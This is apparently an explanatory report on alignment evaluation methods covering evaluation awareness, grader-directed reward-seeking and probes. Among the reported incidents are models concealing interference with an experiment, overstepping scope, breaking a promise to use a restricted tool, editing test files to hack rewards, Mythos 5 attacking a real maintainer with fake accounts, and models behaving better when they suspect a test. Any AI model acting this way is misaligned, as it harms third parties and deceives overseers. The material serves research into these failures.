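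New scenarios turn up new failures. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other kinds of misbehavior in simulated jobs after Anthropic had largely eliminated blackmail in the original tests. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment at an AI company, but its team decides to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 0% on the older honeypots, interfered in 8 of 20 runs but told the team each time.

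The models cannot be ranked by these rates. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trial and error against a few models, especially those two, so it may exploit weaknesses particular to those models. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that concealed nothing in 20 runs could still conceal something up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. The scenario does show that a model can score perfectly on one set of temptations and still take unauthorized action on another.

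### How far one developer's evidence goes

Failures have also appeared outside simulations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in reports on its models before the incidents.

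Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It rates undetected severe misalignment across contexts as very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

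METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

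Jurkovic and colleagues based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities make a model less dangerous whatever its dispositions, so this judgment is weak evidence that the models behave safely for the right reasons. It will also need revisiting as the models improve.

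## Checking whether safe behavior depends on recognizing a test

An evaluator can remove the word "steal" from a prompt and still leave signs that the prompt is a test, such as an unusually tidy dilemma or a company whose files all concern one scandal. Nearly every evaluation contains such signs, which ordinary use may lack. If a model's safe behavior depends on them, crossed tests and tests far from the training data will both overstate how safely the model behaves in use. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness."

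A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that concludes nothing around it is real may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found signs of both. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. But in one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behavior in a simulated test, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

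### Counting statements of awareness

The easiest measure is a count of statements in a model's reasoning or answer that it may be in a test, known as verbalized evaluation awareness. A second language model reads the transcripts and flags these statements. The rate depends heavily on the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioral audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave the same model research tasks at a simulated AI company, and the possibility of a test came up in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it.

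The count also depends on what the judge accepts as awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, separated suspicions that the user is testing the model's abilities from suspicions that the user is testing what it will agree to do. They sampled Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they produced the most awareness.

| What the reasoning mentions | Share of samples | Refusal rate |
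|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Two checkpoints with the same overall rate of test awareness could therefore refuse at very different rates. An evaluator should count suspicions of a safety test separately from suspicions of other kinds of test.

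### Asking a model to tell tests from real use

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so researchers also ask directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each one to a model and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether the request seemed to come from a genuine need. An answer v counts as 1 if it points to an evaluation and 0 if it points to real use, and the transcript's score is the average over K questions:

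P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K)/K.

Across 12 models, the AUC for separating the two kinds of transcript ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A set of questions selected for one model can understate another's AUC by up to 0.08. Every model judged transcripts from Claude models to be more typical of real use, so Li and colleagues recommend taking real-use transcripts from the same family as the model under test.

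A model that seems to recognize a test may only be reacting to the prompt's format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a crossed set in which prompts from tests and from real use each appeared in both a benchmark format and a casual one. Gemma 2 9B distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, but its AUC on the crossed set was 0.508, little better than guessing. The best of the 32 open models on the crossed set reached 0.622. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may depend less on format.

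Direct questions show whether a model can recognize a test when prompted to consider it. Finding out whether that recognition affects what the model does requires comparing its behavior with and without the recognition.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Comparing the refusal rates of samples that mention a test and samples that don't can be misleading when different prompts are pooled, because blatantly harmful prompts produce both more suspicion and more refusals. For example, a model might answer a blatantly harmful prompt and an ambiguous one 100 times each, refusing 90% of the time on the first and 20% on the second, whether or not it mentions a test. If it mentions a test more often on the blatant prompt, the pooled samples that mention one will still have a higher refusal rate.

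| | Blatant prompt | Ambiguous prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test | refuses 36 of 40 | refuses 1 of 5 | refuses 37 of 45 (82%) |
| Does not mention a test | refuses 54 of 60 | refuses 19 of 95 | refuses 73 of 155 (47%) |

The pooled rates differ by 35 percentage points, although mentioning a test makes no difference on either prompt. An evaluator can avoid this error by sampling each prompt many times and, within each prompt, comparing the answers that mention a test with those that don't. Zhuang and Aranguri made the same kind of within-prompt comparison between their two kinds of suspicion. Qwen complied in 57% of the samples that mentioned a test of abilities and 25% of those that mentioned a test of safety.

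The best-known estimate of the effect comes from *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a 2026 study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, report that models in that study mentioned a test in about 3% to 6% of samples, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those samples than in the rest. The effect on a model's overall refusal rate is roughly the share of samples that mention a test times this gap. Even at the top of both ranges, that is about one point (6% of 18). With the same 18-point gap, a model that mentioned a test in 80% of samples would gain about 14 points.

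A gap within one prompt still does not prove that awareness causes refusal, because reasoning that dwells on the dangers of a request may be more likely both to mention a test and to end in a refusal. Researchers try to settle this by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen's reasoning just before the statement of awareness, 66% of the continuations made the same kind of statement again, so the edit had not removed the awareness. They also inserted such statements into reasoning that lacked them, and compliance changed. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction of that change, so only the correlation is reliable.

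### How awareness grew during OLMo 3's training

OLMo 3 is an open family of models with public checkpoints from every stage of training. OLMo 3.1 32B Think had the same training data as OLMo 3 32B Think but about three more weeks of RL, and it mentioned tests nearly twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk used the checkpoints to find out which stages raise awareness of being tested. They sampled eight answers to each of 444 harmful prompts from five public benchmarks, and a judge model flagged every sample whose reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test. They also measured awareness in the training answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data.

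| Stage | Awareness in the model's reasoning | Awareness in the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | about 1.2% | not measured |
| SFT | high throughout, with a mild decline | 21% |
| DPO | much lower | 8% of chosen answers, 1.6% of rejected ones |
| RL | rises by about half on average | not released |

OLMo learned to mention tests during SFT because a fifth of its training answers did so. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, wrote those answers. A checkpoint can therefore mention tests by imitating its training examples, without any strategy.

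The drop at DPO is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many chosen answers that never mention a test. A commenter on the published study objected that DPO responds to the difference between chosen and rejected answers, which here favors awareness. If awareness in the two answers is independent, only the chosen answer mentions a test in about 7.9% of pairs (0.08 × 0.984), and only the rejected one does in about 1.5% (0.92 × 0.016). The preference labels therefore favor awareness by about five to one, so some other property of the chosen answers probably lowered the rate. The datasets in this comparison are also labeled for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the checkpoints are from the 32-billion-parameter model.

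The drop may also be specific to harmful requests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 showed some sign of evaluation awareness in 0.9% of samples before post-training, 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. Both studies found a rise at SFT and another after DPO, but only Bharadwaj and Kirk found a drop at DPO in the larger model.

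During RL, the rate of test awareness rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, the most realistic of the five benchmarks. Fortress had the lowest rate throughout, and the rates on all five benchmarks tended to rise and fall together. The developers have not released the answers the model wrote during RL, so nobody can yet check whether the reward favored answers that mention a test.

Bharadwaj and Kirk then asked whether awareness affected behavior more as it grew. For Fortress questions with both aware and unaware samples, they compared the two refusal rates at each checkpoint. RL seemed to widen the gap, though results varied a lot between checkpoints, and SFT had no clear effect.

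A design of this size gives noisy results. Suppose 5% of samples mention a test. With eight samples per question, about 34 of 100 questions will have both a sample that mentions a test and one that doesn't, and most of those will have only one that does. The standard error of the average gap between the two kinds of sample is then roughly 9 points at most, so a gap of 18 points, the largest that Goodfire and the UK institute reported, would be barely detectable at one checkpoint. An evaluator who wants to track the effect over a training run needs many more samples per question, or fewer checkpoints.

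### Metagaming at OpenAI and awareness at Anthropic

A similar rise took place during the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a period of capabilities-focused RL before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment evaluation samples in which the model identified the task as an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability evaluations, that share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply begun to mention alignment everywhere.

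OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside a scenario's story. Metagaming includes reasoning about what earns reward, and the model need not believe it is being tested. For example, a model may follow an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability evaluations, even where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

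Safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples between the end of that RL period and the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI points out that the model may have learned either to act well for good reasons or to stop writing its metagaming down. Metagaming can also be hard to spot when a model uses unusual words for it. During RL, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be overseeing it, and researchers noticed this only after extensive manual reading.

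According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report a developer publishes with a model) states that stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% over training. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable. They also cite a 2026 OpenAI card that reports evaluation awareness. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Claude Mythos behaving as if it recognized a test while its written reasoning contained no sign of this.

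### Making the test more like real use

Evaluators can also try to remove the signs of testing, as Souly and colleagues did for coding agents. They started with Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions, and copied the system prompt, tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To check whether models could spot the simulation, they took tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code, ran them through it, and asked models to pick the simulated transcript from a pair. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

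The tests that mattered gave a model the chance to sabotage AI safety research, and every model that attempted the comparison could still tell them from real coding sessions. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by the environment, for example by implausible tool results, from awareness caused by the task. They had greatly reduced the first kind, but a high-stakes request looks suspicious however realistic the surroundings are. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that the task's plausibility affected awareness more than the scenario's realism did. Suspicion caused by the task does less damage to a test if the same task would look equally suspicious in real use.

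Another approach is to keep the request the same and change what the prompt says about it. Nayan and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Saying that the situation was real reduced compliance slightly more than mentioning a grader, so the models may simply have become more careful when the prompt stressed that the answer mattered. Comparing only the plain and graded versions would miss this and suggest that models behave better when they expect a test. An evaluator should instead compare the graded and real versions with each other, since each adds a sentence about the setting.

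### Steering the model away from recognizing a test

If an evaluator has access to the weights, there is a way to make a model behave more as if it were in real use without changing the prompt. The method is called steering, and it adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes. Heidari and colleagues built such a vector from 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator:

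v = (1/16) Σ [a(real user) − a(AI evaluator)],

where a is the activation at the last token in a chosen layer. They scaled v to length 1 and added αmv to the activations, where m is the typical size of the activations in that layer and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward real use and a negative one toward evaluation. If safe behavior falls when the model moves toward real use, it may have depended on recognizing the test.

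*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the most prominent example, an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers looked for internal features that had become much stronger during alignment training, and many were associated with fake, suspicious or fictional content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model said less often that it was being tested and showed more misaligned behavior, which brought it closer to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the newer model's measured improvement therefore seems to have depended on recognizing tests. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice a real fraud, and suppressing it would then make the model less safe for reasons unrelated to testing.

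Recognizing a test can also make a model behave less safely. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three layers at once while it responded to 200 harmful requests. Steering toward evaluation made it less safe by 7.5 percentage points, and steering toward real use made it safer by the same amount. Random vectors had no such effect. A standard safety test may therefore slightly understate how safely this model behaves in use.

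Several side effects complicate the reading of such results:

- Strong steering can damage the model. At some strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses to Heidari and colleagues, which a careless judge could count as safe.
- Steering can change the kind of awareness as well as the amount. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen away from awareness, suspicions of a safety test still made up 38% of the remaining statements, compared with 44% before, while suspicions of no stated kind rose from 19% to 42%.
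- The vector may represent something else. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work in which directions that suppress awareness overlapped with directions for the user's intent, and other work in which unrelated vectors suppressed awareness just as well.

An evaluator should therefore repeat the experiment with random and unrelated vectors of the same size, and check that the steered model can still do ordinary tasks. If all the vectors make the model less safe, the drop in safety is weak evidence that its safe behavior depends on recognizing a test.

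### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the test environment also had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model exceeded the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have attacked them only because it thought they were part of the simulation.

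At the UK institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation by replaying the moment before the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and works from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator produced the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

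After about four edits that gave evidence of harm, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Attacks fell to 3 of 25 samples only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated cannot explain why the model carried out an attack it called harmful. In Lazar's terms, it had the analytical competence to recognize the harm but lacked the practical competence to act on it.

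Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5). Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than any other model for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid reason the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning because it favored the conclusion that let the model continue with its task.

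The researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models look far safer, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of samples, although when asked afterward it identified the purpose in 45% of answers. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests.

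Conversely, GPT-6 Astra might behave better when the consequences are real, because in 89% of samples it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of the replays. They still recommend treating harmful actions in simulations that a model recognizes as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real people.

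### Unspoken awareness and measures that disagree

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so removing mentions of the test from its reasoning may not change its behavior. Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to write Python type hints, a harmless coding habit, more often in tests than in real use. They resampled a Nemotron model's reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test, and the model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like contexts. In a smaller Qwen model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Because the researchers trained these models to behave differently in tests, the sizes of the gaps do not carry over to ordinary checkpoints.

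Looking inside the model is not enough to determine which prompts are affected. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models they studied, but its strength on a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most models a random direction predicted this equally well.

The measures also give different rankings of which models are most aware. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across 37 open models. These included how well a model identifies test transcripts, how well it does so when format is controlled, and how strong its internal signal is. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation. Among these models, those that were better at identifying test transcripts changed their answers less when the framing of a harmful request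 changed (a correlation of −0.79), and model size did not explain this. An evaluator should therefore not treat a high recognition score as a sign that a checkpoint's safe behavior depends on being tested.

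## Checking whether safe behavior depends on what the model thinks is rewarded

A model's good behavior can depend on being scored even if the model doesn't think it is being tested. In RL, a grader scores the model's answers, and the model may learn to pursue high scores instead of the behavior its developer intended. Suppose one model keeps its promises because it is honest, while another keeps them because it believes its grader rewards honesty. As long as the grader does reward honesty, both models behave the same and earn the same reward. Training therefore does not favor the honest model, and both models would score the same on an honesty benchmark.

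*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and its beliefs about what earns a high score guide its actions. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. A model can earn a high reward without being a reward-seeker. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points, but it had no concept of a grader. A model may seek reward only in some settings, such as coding tasks that resemble its training, so a measurement applies only to the kind of task tested.

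### Stating the conflict in the prompt

The easiest test to run is to tell the model that the grader rewards one thing and someone else wants another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, gives an example. A user asked a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the checkpoint answered 4.

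Examples like this can detect reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues found that prompts measured it poorly. They gave models short Python tasks and told them which coding style the grader preferred and which style users or OpenAI's leadership preferred. When this information was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 leaned toward the grader by 40 points in one pairing and 19 in the other. When the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a hidden purpose, the model leaned slightly away from the grader in both, and one sample of its output raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a trap.

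The prompt test also showed no consistent growth in reward-seeking between an early and a late o3 checkpoint. The researchers believe that reward-seeking did grow and that the late checkpoint's longer reasoning about oversight hid the growth. They believe this partly because they expected RL to increase reward-seeking, so the missing trend does not by itself discredit the test. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is better evidence against the test, because a one-line label should not change what a model ultimately pursues.

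### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The researchers' alternative changes what the model believes before the test, so that the prompt does not have to mention the conflict. It uses SDF, which Anthropic used to shape a model's values, to teach false facts about who prefers what. The procedure, called contrastive synthetic document finetuning, has five steps:

1. Choose two behaviors that exclude each other. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
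2. Choose an authority to set against the grader. The researchers used the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little to a model writing code, fictional EU laws.
3. Generate two collections of articles, memos, papers and other documents. In one, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on each collection.
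5. Give both copies the same tasks, without stating any of these preferences, and count how often each copy writes comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, because the checkpoint could then imitate that model. The researchers also used the same number of documents and nearly the same number of tokens for each authority, so that neither would have more influence just because the checkpoint had read more about it.

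Write R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) for how often behavior f appears in the copy that learned that grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers the alternative. Then

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means that behavior follows the grader more than the other authority, and a negative gap means the reverse. The invented rates below, which give how often each checkpoint writes comprehensions, show why the documents have to include both authorities. Checkpoint X pursues the grader's approval, and checkpoint Y tries to give users what they want.

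| What the documents taught | Checkpoint X | Checkpoint Y |
|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers comprehensions | 75% | 72% |
| Grader prefers loops | 40% | 42% |
| Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | 70% | 40% |
| Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | 45% | 72% |

When the documents cover only the grader, X shifts by 35 points and Y by 30, so the two look similar. Y shifts because it infers that users probably want whatever the grader rewards. When the documents also cover users, the grader gap is 70 − 45 = 25 points for X and 40 − 72 = −32 points for Y.

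Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and it undermined their first experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents that taught it only that EU law favored comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and it wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities shifted by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described.

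The researchers report most gaps in log-odds, replacing each rate p with ln[p/(1 − p)], because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. X's gap is 1.05 in these units. A checkpoint whose rate moved from 90% to 98% would have a gap of 8 percentage points, but 1.69 in log-odds.

### The grader gap over o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of o3, without safety training. They tested three pairs of coding styles: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or stops when one occurs. In ten of the 14 coding tests, the code was part of an ethical conflict, such as writing an airline's compliance report when every sensor reading is over the legal limit. Only the style of the code counted toward the gap.

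Averaged over the 14 tests, the grader gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 for each comparison. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed flat or changed much less. So RL had not simply made the model more responsive to any preference it had recently learned.

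The increase was clear on short Python tasks but less certain on real programming exercises, where the probability of an increase was 0.60 to 0.81, depending on which authority was set against the grader. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

A later checkpoint might also follow the documents more just because it remembers them better. On the ten ethical tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 11% of its longest reasoning traces, and the early one in about 1%. The researchers repeated the analysis using only samples that recalled a preference correctly, and the average gap still grew. This is a weak check, because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on any of those ten tasks. In the four other tests, the preferences mentioned in the reasoning were almost always the grader's, so the increase in recall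 may itself be part of reward-seeking.

### Promises kept for the grader

Coding style has no moral weight, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In their promise test, a model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish a task, but it can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. These are the rates at which the early and late checkpoints broke the promise, from about 300 samples each:

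| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise 91% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the copy that learned this would probably conclude that training had produced an honest model. The late checkpoint also mostly acted against the leadership's wishes in both conditions, which is hard to explain as an attempt to serve the developer.

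In one sample the researchers selected, the checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. After predicting that the unit tests would fail if it stayed honest, it made the promise and used the tool anyway.

The documents described situations much like the promise test, in which some constraint blocks a task, so this similarity might explain part of the effect. In a second test, the model is threatened with bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one, which makes that explanation less likely. Both sets of documents also lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. None of these rates applies to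 the o3 that OpenAI released, which did go through safety training.

### Trying the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows a real checkpoint's aims in advance, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose aims they had set. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, the copy trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions.

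On the three other kinds of coding test, the method still identified the copies trained to please the grader and leadership. The copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader on all three. The original gpt-oss-120b had favored the grader even more, so training had moved this copy toward users, but not far enough to reverse the preference. A change in the gap is therefore easier to interpret than its sign. If one authority's documents are more convincing, that could favor it at every checkpoint, but it would not by itself make the gap grow.

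A more independent check used two models that the AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks. Both had learned to reward-hack, or earn reward without doing the task as intended, by editing the files that tested their code. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the model had apparently learned something broader than that specific behavior.

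For Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, the average rose only from 2 points to 15. This matches Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had picked up reward hacking less strongly. However, the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to another company's model. Some of the change could also be noise, since each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times with an earlier recipe, the rates spanned 4 to 6 points, even though the document collections overlapped by more than 80%.

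### What the fine-tuning costs and changes

The full set of style tests requires 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint (three pairs of styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions), or 144 for the four o3 checkpoints. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens. An evaluator testing one question, such as whether honesty depends on the grader, needs two copies per checkpoint, although repeating each run would show how much the result varies.

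Fine-tuning also weakened the disposition it was meant to detect. Before fine-tuning on the documents, the three models trained to please one authority acted on its wishes in 67% to 72% of samples from a separate test. Afterward, they did so in 37% to 46%, though they still clearly favored the authority they were trained to please. The researchers did not broadly compare the models on unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning, so they may have missed other side effects.

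A model that recognizes the documents as planted could treat the exercise as a test. The researchers searched about 80,000 samples for signs of this and found one, in which a reward-hacking model considered that the grader's preference might be a red herring. The search could find only doubts that a model wrote down, and more capable models may become more suspicious. A gap near zero on a new model is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the beliefs did not take hold. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results.

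A large gap also has more than one possible explanation. The documents presented the grader as OpenAI's own, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes reasoned that OpenAI's policies outrank a user's request. So when the model favors the grader over users, it may be deferring to OpenAI. That explanation is less convincing when the model favors the grader over OpenAI's leadership.

The gap also cannot show why a model seeks the grader's approval. A terminal reward-seeker seeks approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one uses it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Both change their behavior when their beliefs about the grader change, so both can have a large gap. Their behavior could differ sharply once oversight no longer affects that other goal, because the instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to satisfy the grader.

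### Grader awareness at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early training snapshots that speculated about a grader nobody had mentioned. While adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, one snapshot listed what "the grader probably checks" and compared the post with that list. These tasks did contain hints that no ordinary user was present, such as a computer with only one usable application. Anthropic found no clear cases of similar reasoning in the final model, which behaved better overall than earlier models.

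Written reasoning may not show all of this awareness. Anthropic sampled activations at 50 random tokens in each of many RL episodes, translated them into text with a tool, and used a classifier to flag thoughts about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier flagged such thoughts even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Across all sampled episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, it classified the awareness as exploitative in 0.5%, meaning that the model was adapting its behavior to game the grader. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, and the 5% is an average over post-training that may not describe the final model.

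These findings show awareness of a grader, but that awareness need not affect what a model does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 comes closer to showing that it does. As Højmark and colleagues summarize it, the model's activations distinguished environments that were easier to exploit for reward from harder ones, and this distinction grew over training, along with reasoning about graders that the model did not write out. Steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward, but it doesn't show whether the model would act against its developer's wishes to earn more.

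## Reading a checkpoint with probes, and the controls they need

A model that answers a harmful request may still represent the request internally as harmful, and behavioral tests cannot show whether it does. Researchers look for such representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Like the model, a probe can learn shortcuts, so its results need controls.

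### What a linear probe measures

To build a probe for harm, an evaluator runs labeled prompts through the checkpoint and records the activations at one layer and one token position, often the last token. Each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe computes

z(h) = w · h + b

and flags the prompt as harmful when z is above zero. Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b, while the model stays the same. In logistic regression, a common choice, the probability of harm is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training picks the w and b that make the correct labels most likely.

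Probes are deliberately simple because a powerful classifier could itself learn to detect harm from whatever information about the words remains in the activations, so its success would be weak evidence about the model. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect harm, the model already represents the distinction in a form that later layers could easily use, though a probe cannot show whether they do.

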